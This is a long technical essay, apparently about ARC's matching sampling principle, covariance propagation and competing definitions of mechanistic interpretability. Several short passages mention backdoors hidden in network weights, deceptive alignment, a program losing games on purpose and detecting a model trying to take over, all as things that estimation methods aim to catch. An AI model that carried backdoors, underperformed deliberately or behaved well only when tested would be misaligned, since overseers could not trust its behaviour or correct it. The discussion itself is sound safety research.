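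This expectation is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle, because an estimator that exactly tied with sampling on every network would meet all three conditions. ARC is relying on the guess that the only way to match sampling on every network without induction is to use structure so thoroughly that exact ties become rare. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the stronger conjecture that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra compute than the best empirical method does.

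### Where the advice would come from

Knowing that good advice exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits into a set of weights. Under this version, every such algorithm has a corresponding explaining algorithm E that takes the same random bits, produces the advice and needs at most about as much time as T. The error condition now averages over the random bits as well as the contexts. In practice, E would follow the training run and add to the advice as the network acquires structure. If explaining a network takes as much compute as training it, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

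E has to watch the training because the finished weights may hide what matters. Hilton gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's behaviour. There may be no efficient way to detect one from the weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center makes the same point by noting that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its output for each input. Analysing the weights of a network scrambled this way would be hopeless, but the training run would have passed through the unscrambled structure.

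Finding the advice is the weakest part of the plan. Christiano thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Winer thinks the advice will probably consist of compressed descriptions. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm could in principle reproduce the whole network, given the same random bits. That program would take far too long to run, so Winer imagines a series of longer programs that run faster. He calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

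ARC doesn't require that an estimator be able to check its advice, and its reason fits somewhat awkwardly with the word "deductive". Suppose a training algorithm tries huge numbers of candidate weights and keeps a set whose average output is unusually high by luck. E has observed the search and can record in the advice that the weights are lucky. E has no short proof of this, so the estimator has to take the claim as given. ARC admits that this seems a little at odds with its view that advice describes structure and not luck. Its compromise is that advice may include luck that the training process selected for, but not accidental luck.

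An estimate of this kind is deductive only in the sense that it follows from the weights and premises that nobody has checked. Requiring checkable advice would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights. For the network with 327,680 weights, that is 327,680 times as long as sampling takes, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

### Winer's four cases

Winer gives the definition as a prohibition: never assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. He applies it to every object in the analysis as well as to the whole network, and lists four inferences that it forbids:

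- A model's loss was low on 100 random inputs, so its average loss is low.
- A neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 were correlated on 100 sampled inputs, so they are correlated in general.
- The same two neurons were correlated on 100 samples from a mechanistically calculated model of layer 4, so they are correlated in general.
- Someone built a very complicated object mechanistically from the network and ran it on 100 samples, so the sample average is the object's true average.

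The last two cases make the rule much stricter than a ban on running the network on random inputs. Someone could use covariance propagation to get a normal distribution for layer 4, draw 100 sets of activations from it and pass them through the remaining layers. The network is never run on an input, and the first half of the calculation is purely deductive. Winer's rule still forbids averaging the results, because doing so assumes that the 100 draws are typical of all other possible draws.

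In the earlier example of the alarm with three independent conditions, multiplying the three probabilities is deduction, but measuring each one by sampling is induction, so the estimate as a whole does not count as mechanistic under this rule.

Winer connects this strictness to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it is being tested. Developers who worry about that can't trust the model's good behaviour on the inputs they tried. A part's behaviour on a sample is the same kind of evidence, so Winer's rule doesn't accept it for the parts either.

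The rule doesn't specify how to treat the unseen cases. In the hundred-inputs example, the estimator still assigns them the value 0 from mean propagation, which may be badly wrong. Winer grants that an estimator built on default assumptions can perform terribly. ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, some argument would correct it and could be included in the advice.

Winer also associates "mechanistic" with a looser and, he suspects, much weaker idea, which is breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that can't combine to cause harm. The pieces have to be both simple and independent of one another. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but examining neurons one at a time would miss any deception because it would lie in how they interact.

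Winer uses "independence" to mean that the pieces are subjectively uncorrelated, as judged by a smart gambler with limited computing power. Such a gambler might give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of π is even and see no connection between that and the next election. The digit is already fixed, so the probability only describes what the gambler can work out. Many of ARC's estimates are sums of terms that are uncorrelated in this sense.

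An estimate that measures each of the alarm's three conditions by sampling breaks the "never assume" rule. But if the conditions are simple as well as independent, they are pieces that can't conspire, so the estimate fits the looser idea. A reader who prefers the looser idea would therefore have to accept some methods that ARC rejects.

### Could the principle define mechanistic interpretability?

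Hilton says that very few edge cases remain, and he decides them by asking whether a method found the reasons or ever assumed that unknown reasons were at work. He is also excited by the possibility that the matching sampling principle could formalise mechanistic interpretability itself. Other attempts to define an explanation of a network have used things like causal diagrams. Hilton proposes instead that an explanation is any string that allows an estimator to make good deductive estimates.

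The definition is attractive because it judges explanations by how useful they are for a task. ARC previously tried to set formal standards based on how much surprise an explanation removed, but Hilton says it was always confusing to work out why any particular standard was necessary. Under this definition, researchers could choose some input distributions, give two competing explanations to an estimator and compare the errors. Hilton says this isn't the only way to judge an explanation, but it would give numerical results.

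However, the principle's third condition is the word "mechanistic", so using the principle to define mechanistic interpretability is circular until that word is defined. Dropping the condition doesn't work, because plain sampling meets the other two without advice, and the empty string would then count as an explanation of every network.

One could require the advice to make an estimator more accurate than any method that uses the same amount of compute without advice. The empty string would fail this purely numerical test. But the test would accept advice that only specifies where a sampler should look, and it would no longer depend on ARC's deductive definition. Hilton says that a formal definition would make ARC's work much easier, though he thinks the project might succeed without one.

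### Explanations that nobody can read

Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't aim for explanations that people can understand, because it expects the mathematical structure of neural networks to be far too complicated for anyone to grasp in full. Its advice is meant for an algorithm, and could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to read. Hilton says "explanation" may be a poor word for such an object. In the formal conjecture, the advice is a string of bits, and in practice it might be something like a matrix broken down into simpler factors.

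A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what this would mean for a chess program. Christiano answered that a good explanation should let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. It should also help find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying assumptions that the program's success depends on and then breaking them. But the explanation would not teach anyone chess, and people could extract the rules only by asking a precise question whose answer was the rules.

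Christiano expects evidence that the program has stopped trying to win to appear in its estimated chance of winning. The explanation would never contain a statement of this in words. If the program sometimes loses on purpose, the mechanism responsible affects its chance of winning, so an estimator that accounts for the mechanism will give a lower chance in those games.

For ARC's purposes, a number like this may be enough, because developers can train a model to lower the estimate without understanding the reasoning behind it. But nobody can catch a mistake in the advice by reading it. Since the estimator may not be able to check the advice either, confidence would have to rest on a general guarantee that the explaining algorithm works. The guarantee in "train and explain" is an average over training runs, so the estimate could still be badly wrong in a rare run.

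The estimate also depends on asking the right question. Christiano suggests asking how likely people would be to find something that looked horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. He expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, unless the investigation would miss the takeover.

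## The view that mechanistic means causal and understandable

For most interpretability researchers, a mechanistic account of a network is a causal one that identifies which parts of the network produce some behaviour and explains how. Many also want people to be able to follow the account, a requirement ARC is willing to give up. The exact wording varies. ARC uses "mechanistic" without a formal definition, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share one for "mechanistic description".

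### Four uses of the word

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe four meanings that researchers give to "mechanistic interpretability":

- The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, at the level of the values it computes between input and output.
- The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations.
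- The narrow cultural sense covers any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
- The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

In the narrow technical sense, a causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects in a regular way. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads. Attention heads are components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. When a model reads "ABABA", some heads locate an earlier "A" and others attend to the letter after it, so the model predicts "B". This explanation is mechanistic because it is causal and concerns what happens inside the model. Tests that only compare inputs with outputs don't meet this definition, nor does a finding that some neuron's activity correlates with a certain kind of input.

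Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing their work to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. That comparison doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, though reverse-engineering a network requires looking inside it. Many researchers began applying the term to any inspection of a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work rarely mentions causality.

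The cultural senses of "mechanistic" developed separately. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016. Around 2021, a second group, many of them drawn by worries about AI safety, began similar work and published it mostly on blogs and forums. Neel Nanda, a leading member of the newer group, avoided a strict definition in a popular guide and wrote that the field "feels distinct". He counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. The older group also adopted the label as it attracted students and funding.

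These cultural senses don't help decide whether a method is mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether their lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability or AI alignment communities. Covariance propagation would probably count because ARC works on alignment, but the same formulas for means and variances would not have counted when Frey and Hinton published them in 1999.

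Covariance propagation counts as mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it works directly from the weights. But so does almost any other method that involves looking inside a network, so the dispute is about the narrow technical sense. Wu and colleagues cite *Mechanistic?* when they compare their methods to those of mechanistic interpretability, but that paper lists four senses, and the citation doesn't show which one they mean.

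### Completeness and understanding

Reverse-engineering a whole network and producing something that people can understand are different goals, and different researchers ask for each.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Geiger, Mueller and others who study causality in neural networks call an explanation mechanistic only if it traces a complete causal path from input to output. An explanation based on induction heads fails this test because it covers only part of the path. It would also have to show how the model recognises that "ABABA" repeats a two-letter pattern, and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction. This requirement would exclude most early work in the field, and few researchers have adopted it.

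Elhage and colleagues require understanding, which they compare to having readable source code. The organisers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability also require it, and their definition refers to "human-understandable mechanisms". Both definitions mention reverse engineering, but neither requires an unbroken path.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set two criteria for a mechanistic analysis: it must deal with the model's internals, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching a component off. The criteria require neither completeness nor human understanding. The survey describes the field's methods as "largely human-centric", which is an observation about what researchers want, and it allows that a network may use concepts for which people have no words.

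An explanation of a network can be complete or understandable without being both. The full list of a network's weights, together with the rules for applying them, is a complete causal account, but nobody can understand a large network by reading it. An explanation based on induction heads is easy to understand, but it covers only part of what the network does.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four criteria

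Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more detailed definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself. A language model only assigns a probability to each possible next word. A product built on it adds other parts, such as a rule for choosing the word and tools for the model to use. Explaining an answer by reading the model's written-out reasoning is not model-level, because it explains the whole system.

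An ontic explanation refers to things that exist in the model, whereas other explanations use idealisations to make a phenomenon easier to predict. To explain why some networks suddenly switch from memorising to generalising, Varma and colleagues supposed that some circuits are more "efficient" than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this as an example of an explanation that is not ontic, because efficiency is a hypothetical quantity and not a part of the network.

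A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. Ice cream sales rise with the temperature, but that correlation doesn't describe how one leads to the other. Saying that the heart is for pumping blood explains its purpose but not how it pumps. A linguist who explains the structure of a sentence by universal laws of grammar also leaves out the steps that produced it.

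According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a falsifiable explanation yields testable predictions. If induction heads explain why a model continues "ABABA" with "B", disabling them should make the model worse at continuing repeated patterns. If the model does just as well without them, that is evidence against the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be faithful to the network at every layer, meaning that the intermediate values an explanation implies should match the network's actual activations. Matching the output is not enough, because two programs can give the same answers by different methods.

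Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave human understanding out of their four criteria and treat it as a separate conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong version, people could understand everything important about how a suitable class of intelligent systems behaves, and in its weak version, most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the output but which no person could grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field can't succeed without the conjecture, but not that it is true. They are less neutral about understanding than their criteria suggest, however, because they regard an explanation as a compression that helps someone understand. A zip file, they point out, compresses data without explaining it, and advice that nobody can read seems closer to a zip file than to an explanation.

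### Laws and mechanisms in the philosophy of science

The contrast between causal steps and general laws comes from the philosophy of science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also traces mechanistic interpretability to earlier work on mechanisms in that field.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), treated an explanation as a deductive argument from general laws and particular conditions to a description of the thing to be explained. At least one law must be necessary for the argument, and the premises must be true and empirically testable. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and its column drops briefly before it rises. The laws of heat, together with the facts about the glass and the mercury, imply the drop because the glass warms and expands first. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanations and predictions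 have the same logical form and differ only in whether one already knows the conclusion.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver, with biology mainly in mind, defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. One of their main examples is the way a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The cell releases molecules, which cross a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. On their account, an explanation shows how each stage produces the next, and it doesn't have to appeal to a general law.

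ARC's emphasis on deduction resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation in many ways. In covariance propagation, the weights and the input distribution are the particular conditions, and the rules of probability serve as the laws. The estimate follows from these without observing the network run. Hilton's proposal to judge an explanation by the estimates it supports also resembles the view that explaining and predicting have the same form. Deductive-statistical explanation, which Hempel set out in 1965, is an even closer match. It derives a probability mathematically from other probabilities. For example, if a die shows six one time in six and the throws are independent, the probability of two sixes in two throws is 1/36.

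But ARC is stricter than Hempel and Oppenheim about where premises come from. They allowed laws learned from observation, as nearly all scientific laws are. Someone who had seen many white swans might adopt "all swans are white" as a law and deduce that the next swan will be white. ARC would reject this as induction, because the law assumes that unseen swans resemble the seen ones. ARC is less strict about whether premises are true, which Hempel and Oppenheim required. Covariance propagation, for example, sets three-way dependence to zero even where it exists.

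Neither Hempel and Oppenheim's standard nor ARC's rule depends on the direction of cause. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Philosophers have long used such cases against Hempel and Oppenheim. Similarly, if an output neuron always equals twice a hidden neuron, ARC's rule allows one to deduce the hidden neuron's average from the output's average.

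Covariance propagation always runs from causes to effects, so it fits Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms better than ARC's rule requires. The neurons are the entities, adding and applying ReLU are the activities, and the layers are the organisation. ARC's definition is therefore closer to Hempel and Oppenheim's account, although covariance propagation, one of ARC's main methods, also looks like a description of a mechanism.

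### Covariance propagation, criterion by criterion

Covariance propagation on an MLP is model-level because it deals only with the network. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, a model-level explanation should not focus on the "sampling method", but that phrase refers to the rule for choosing a language model's next word, not to Monte Carlo sampling.

ARC's longer-term plans fit this criterion less well. A member of Hilton's audience objected that real threats would probably involve complex, interactive behaviour rather than a single input. Hilton agreed that the approach would have to cover a model that produces text step by step and perhaps runs programs along the way, which he called "scarily ambitious". Ayonrinde and Jaburi would class this as a system rather than a model, though they grant that the field's focus on models is a historical accident.

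Covariance propagation only partly meets the ontic criterion. Neurons and weights exist in the network, and a neuron's average activation over a given input distribution is a fact about it. But the normal distribution that stands in for each layer is an idealisation, and in the small worked network it gave about 9% probability to values that the last neuron never receives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also expect explanations to identify features, the variables that matter in the computation, and covariance propagation doesn't do this. They say features are generally not individual neurons.

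Covariance propagation does better on causal steps. It passes through every layer in order, leaving no gap between input and output. It calculates each layer's numbers from the network's own weights, which determine that layer's values, rather than inferring them from associations. This answers a possible objection that a covariance is just the kind of statistical association that Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast with causes. The method fails Barez and colleagues' stricter wording, though, because nobody intervenes on the network.

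Falsifiability is the easiest criterion to meet. Covariance propagation predicts an average for every neuron in every layer, and these predictions can be checked by sampling, which means running the network many times. A wrong prediction shows that the normal model was too crude in that neuron's layer or an earlier one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion of faithfulness at every layer has to be adapted for covariance propagation. Under their definition, an explanation should reproduce the network's activations on the inputs in question, but covariance propagation doesn't give activations for any particular input. The natural substitute is to compare averages layer by layer. AIcrowd's contest collects the necessary data, since contestants have to submit an estimate for every neuron after every layer, but it scores only the last layer. Even this adapted test would not distinguish ARC's methods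 from sampling, because running the network on an input reproduces every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

People can't understand the network from the estimator's results. For a layer of 256 neurons, these are 256 means and 32,896 variances and covariances, and computing the next layer's values from them uses 65,536 weights. A person can follow the general procedure, but it is the same for every network, so it doesn't explain how this one works.

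### The best case on each side

The best argument for counting covariance propagation as mechanistic in the field's sense is that one can use it to answer causal questions without intervening on the network. Neuroscientists disable a brain region partly because they can't see everything it connects to. An MLP's weights specify every connection, so one can remove a neuron from the equations and recalculate.

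In the worked network, h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Removing h₂ lowers the true average of y from 0.167 to 0.083 and the estimate from covariance propagation from 0.153 to 0.046. The estimate changes in the right direction, but its fall is a little over a quarter too large.

Wu and colleagues have used such predictions to train a network. Their estimates are differentiable, so they can calculate how a slight change in any weight would change the estimated average. Using cumulant propagation, they trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce an estimated loss. This was only slightly less efficient than ordinary training. It could hardly have worked if the predicted effects of changing the weights had been mostly wrong.

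Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can often read information from a network's activations that the network never uses. Covariance propagation also avoids the common mistake of treating such information as part of the computation, because anything in one layer can affect the estimate only through the weights that carry it forward.

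Barez and colleagues' requirement for interventions might be easy to meet. They say that a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from activations, is not mechanistic by itself but can become so when researchers use its results to intervene on the model. Similarly, researchers could delete neurons from a network, measure the effects and compare them with the predictions of covariance propagation.

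The best argument against counting the estimator as mechanistic is that it doesn't explain what any neuron is for. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component affects behaviour, showing what job it does and showing how the jobs fit together. An intervention alone shows only that the component matters. When scientists suddenly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing is disrupted at once, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden disruption therefore doesn't show that the region's job is to produce song. Transformers pose a similar problem, because later components can partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads.

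Covariance propagation can show how much each neuron matters to the average, but it describes every neuron the same way, as adding up its inputs and applying ReLU. A person can give a better description of the worked network, in which h₁ and h₂ together compute |x| and the last neuron outputs the amount by which |x| exceeds 1. This description gives each neuron a role, explains the output on any single input and leads to the exact average. It also implies that without h₂ the network responds only to positive inputs, so by symmetry the average must halve. Covariance propagation represents the relation between h₁ and h₂ only as a covariance of −0.159, and it predicts that removing h₂ lowers the average by 70%.

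The argument against is the stronger of the two, because interpretability researchers are looking for roles like these. But its strength depends on there being roles to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of trained networks, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that researchers want to explain how a network generalises from its training data. The networks on which ARC's methods do well have random weights and have learned nothing, so their neurons may have no roles to explain. On a trained network, though, the same calculation would leave out any circuits that training had produced.

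### A listener's question about graphs

A listener asked Hilton how ARC's sense of "mechanistic" differs from the usual one, which the listener associated with Neel Nanda. Hilton was unsure whether ARC's polynomial methods contained the graph in question, a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which is a diagram of one-way connections without loops. Hilton said the two ideas might even be the same.

In a trivial sense, there is always a DAG, because an MLP is itself one, with neurons as nodes and weights as arrows. Covariance propagation follows all the arrows. Interpretability researchers usually want a circuit, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a group of components that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. Covariance propagation does not select such a group.

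The polynomial algorithm that Hilton had in mind shows the difference between the two senses of "mechanistic" more clearly. It estimates the probability that all the output neurons are active at once in a single layer of ReLU neurons with normally distributed inputs. It processes the output neurons one at a time while maintaining a polynomial approximation to a probability density. But neurons in the same layer don't act on one another, so this order doesn't correspond to anything in the network. The estimate is deductive by ARC's standard, but its steps are not causal. Someone who accepts covariance propagation because it follows the network's causal order would not have that reason to accept this algorithm.

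### Estimation and interpretability

AIcrowd's distinction between mechanistic estimation and mechanistic interpretability seems to conflict with Hilton's hope that the matching sampling principle could formalise the latter.

Part of the conflict arises because AIcrowd describes interpretability too narrowly, as understanding what neurons represent. The definitions from Saphra and Wiegreffe and from Ayonrinde and Jaburi are about how a network computes its outputs, and what a neuron represents is only part of that. Someone might discover that a neuron activates on the word "blue" and still not know what the network does with that information.

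The distinction between interpretability and estimation holds for the contest itself, because contestants receive no advice and work on random networks, whose neurons have not learned to represent anything. Hilton's hope concerns the advice, which would explain a trained network's structure. He said that interpretability researchers have been looking for ways to evaluate their methods on tasks with a real use in safety, and offered low probability estimation as one such task. On this reading, interpretability supplies the explanation and estimation tests it, so Hilton's hope is compatible with treating the two as distinct activities.

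Disagreement remains over advice that supports accurate estimates but no person can understand. Hilton would accept it as an explanation, but Elhage and colleagues' definition would exclude it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria would allow it to be unreadable but require it to refer to real parts of the network and the causal steps between them. ARC's conjecture does not require this. The Hermite coefficients that ARC proposed as advice for networks with one very wide hidden layer would not meet the requirement, because they describe the function the network computes without referring to any component inside it.

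## The view that any random sampling disqualifies a method

*Competing with sampling*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the rule of thumb that a deductive algorithm "avoids any random or pseudorandom sampling". This is much simpler than ARC's other tests and doesn't involve causes or reasons. ARC calls the rule "not entirely correct" and recommends it only for following the post.

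Descriptions written for the 2026 estimation contest leave out the qualification. In its announcement, ARC explains "mechanistic" as avoiding black-box sampling entirely, and AIcrowd repeats the phrase on the contest page. Hilton was more careful when a listener asked what it means to estimate something mechanistically. He said it roughly means not using sampling, then gave the contrast between deduction and induction as a slightly more formal version.

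Nobody appears to have defended the rule in print as an exact definition. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an informal introduction to ARC's post, comes closest, remarking that the word "mechanistic" should exclude estimates obtained by sampling. But it defines the word as deduction from structure, and the ban on sampling is only one consequence of that definition.

### What the rule has going for it

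Anyone can apply the rule by reading a program's code. AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas*, a page of suggestions for contestants, includes a short Monte Carlo program in which one line calls a random-number generator to produce the inputs. A reader who spots that line can classify the program without knowing anything about neural networks. To apply ARC's full definition, the reader would have to work out whether any step relies on unchecked cases resembling checked ones, an assumption that isn't written in the code.

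People can also apply the rule without a theory of explanation. Those who disagree about causes, components and human understanding can still agree on whether a program draws random numbers. This consistency makes the rule worth having even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

Finally, the rule excludes plain sampling. Something has to, because plain sampling meets the matching sampling principle's other two conditions and is the most obvious way to make the principle trivial. Like Winer's criterion, the rule also excludes drawing samples from a calculated model of one layer, because the program still calls the random number generator.

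### Why pseudorandom numbers count

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called the seed and calculates a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a rule that banned only true randomness would allow nearly every Monte Carlo program.

Fixing the seed removes any remaining randomness. AIcrowd's *Estimator Contract*, which sets the technical requirements for contest entries, provides a seed for each run, 0 by default, so that contestants can reproduce random steps. A Monte Carlo program that always starts from seed 0 runs the same 10,000 inputs and returns the same estimate for a given network every time. But it still infers the average over all inputs, including those it never ran, from the average of 10,000 outputs.

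Sampling is still inductive when the inputs are fixed in advance, but the inference is, if anything, weaker, because randomness makes the induction reliable. With fresh random inputs, the mean squared error is σ²/N for every network. With inputs known in advance, someone could build a network that outputs 1 on those 10,000 inputs and 0 on all others, and the program would always estimate 1.

The same applies to random inputs drawn beforehand and stored in a file. The contest allows precomputed files, so a sampling program might never call a random number generator. Anyone applying the rule would then have to find out where the stored numbers came from, as well as read the code.

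### Random choice without induction

In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes an estimator that can break the rule and still be mechanistic. The task is to compare how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors and how many have an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the quantity to estimate is

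S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰.

S is the share of numbers in the first group minus the share in the second, so 0 means an equal split and 0.04 means 52% to 48%.

Suppose someone picks m = 1,000 numbers at random, factorises them, and finds that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. The values of λ then add up to 40. A sampler divides by the number of cases checked:

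40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

Winer's estimator divides by the number of cases that exist:

40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

Both estimators use the same 1,000 randomly chosen numbers. The sampler divides by 1,000, which amounts to assuming that the other billion or so numbers also split 52 to 48. Winer instead starts by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. Under those assumptions, checking one number gives no information about the others, so every unchecked number keeps its default value of 0, and each checked number moves the estimate by only one part in 2³⁰.

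If the presumptions are right, Winer's answer is also far more accurate. Replacing λ with 2³⁰ independent coin tosses would typically put S about 0.00003 from zero, while the typical error of a 1,000-number sample is about 0.03. A sum of 40 is then unremarkable, and dividing it by 1,000 gives an estimate that is mostly noise. Winer says that mathematicians have proved the even split but not the lack of correlation, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the values are correlated, the estimate might be poor, but the estimator would still not have treated its 1,000 numbers as typical.

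Winer points out that the estimator could just as well check the numbers from 1 to m. Chance only decides where it looks.

A defender of the rule could reply that Winer's estimator doesn't "sample", because it never treats the chosen numbers as representative. But on that reading, a call to the random-number generator is no longer enough to disqualify a method. One also has to work out what the program assumes about the numbers it didn't check. That is Winer's own criterion, and it requires the kind of judgement that the simpler rule was attractive for avoiding. ARC's newer phrase "black-box sampling" doesn't solve the problem either, since the estimator obtains only the value of λ at each chosen number.

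The rule would also exclude an estimator that learns from sampled real-world data what inputs to expect, which Winer allows.

### Induction without random choice

Someone who checked the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and divided the count that passed by 1,000 would be generalising without any randomness. Evenly spaced grids are a more familiar example of this. Winer doesn't discuss them, but his criterion applies to them directly.

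Suppose a program estimates the average of a function f(x) over all x between 0 and 1 by evaluating f at the hundred points 0.005, 0.015, …, 0.995 and averaging the results. It draws no random numbers, so a rule against random sampling allows it. But it relies on f behaving between the points much as it does at them.

The function f(x) = sin²(100πx) equals 1 at all of those points, so the program's estimate is 1, but the true average is 1/2. If the grid moves by half a step, to 0, 0.01, …, 0.99, the estimate becomes 0. A hundred random points would typically give an estimate within about 0.035 of the true average. The program extrapolates from the points it checked to the whole function, just as a sampler does when it gets a hundred outputs of 1 and estimates an average of 1. The program's extrapolation is less justified, because nothing makes evenly spaced points typical.

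The verdict changes if someone first uses the formula for f to work out how fast f can change. If its slope is never steeper than K, each checked value limits the values around it, which justifies extending each result to the neighbouring points. The average over this grid is then wrong by at most K/400, or 0.0025 for K = 1. For sin²(100πx), K is about 314 and the bound is about 0.79, which is too large for the grid's average to be trusted.

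ReLU networks allow derivations of this kind because the output of ReLU never changes faster than its input. In the small network with h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), neither hidden neuron can change faster than x, so y can change at most twice as fast as x. That gives K = 2 without running the network. One could then estimate the average of y on a fine grid and use K to bound the error.

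The code for the grid may be identical whether or not anyone has derived a bound on the slope, so reading the code isn't always enough to apply Winer's criterion. The no-sampling rule mostly avoids this problem.

Winer's own default assumptions complicate this verdict on grids, because they include treating every function as a low-degree polynomial. If an estimator may assume that f is such a polynomial, a grid seems deductive again, since enough points determine a polynomial everywhere. Counting the grid as deductive on this basis would stretch the criterion too far. Cumulant propagation gets its polynomials from the known formula for ReLU, whereas the grid program would have to fit its polynomial to the outputs it had computed, and would use the assumption only to extend those outputs to points it had not checked.

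### A fixed set of points in ARC's contest

Ordinary grids are infeasible for large networks. With 256 inputs, even two values per input give 2²⁵⁶ combinations, which is more than 10⁷⁷. But much smaller sets of points chosen in advance exist, and contestants have used them.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes a contest entry for networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The entry runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs and averages the outputs. An algebraic construction spreads these inputs so evenly over a sphere that, for any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over the points equals the average over the whole sphere. The entry ignores the weights when choosing the points, and repeated runs give identical estimates. One trace of chance remains, since a seed that the contestant selected on practice networks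 fixes how the whole set is rotated.

The write-up calls the switch from randomised points to fixed ones the "first mechanistic step". That broadly fits the no-sampling rule, but under Winer's criterion only parts of the entry qualify. An exact formula gives the averages after the first layer. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of contest entries, explains that the effect of an input's length can also be calculated exactly, because these networks have no added constants and so doubling an input doubles every activation. Only the average over directions remains, which the entry estimates by generalising from 66,048 inputs to all the others. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial of degree five, and the write-up doesn't use a network's weights to derive how much the difference matters.

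The survey classifies fixed point sets separately from both Monte Carlo and methods that propagate a distribution. That category describes the entry better than "mechanistic" does, because the entry draws no random inputs but still relies on running the network and averaging.

A later proof makes the case less clear. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update to the survey, reports a theorem by another contestant, kaileh57, who had used the same kind of point set. The theorem states that, for an idealised, infinitely wide random network of the same depth, no fixed set of up to 66,048 points with non-negative weights can reduce the relevant measure of error by more than about 0.02%. This result depends on how strongly the architecture links a network's outputs at different inputs, so it provides a derived form of smoothness.

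The theorem gives a better reason to generalise than the σ²/N formula, which holds for any function. But it describes random networks on average, and the entry still doesn't deduce its estimate from the weights of the particular network it is given. kaileh57 also derived the theorem only after submitting, so the justification for generalising improved without any change to the submitted code.

### The loophole reopens

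Fixed points also undermine the claim that the rule protects the matching sampling principle. Suppose a network has p equally likely inputs, where p is a prime number, and someone numbers them from 0 to p − 1. An estimator starts at input a and moves forward b places at a time, going back to the beginning whenever it passes the end, until it has run N inputs:

a, a + b, a + 2b, …

If a and b were random, any two of these inputs would be independent, which is all the σ²/N formula requires. The squared error averaged over every possible choice of a and b is therefore σ²/N, so at least one choice has a squared error of σ²/N or less.

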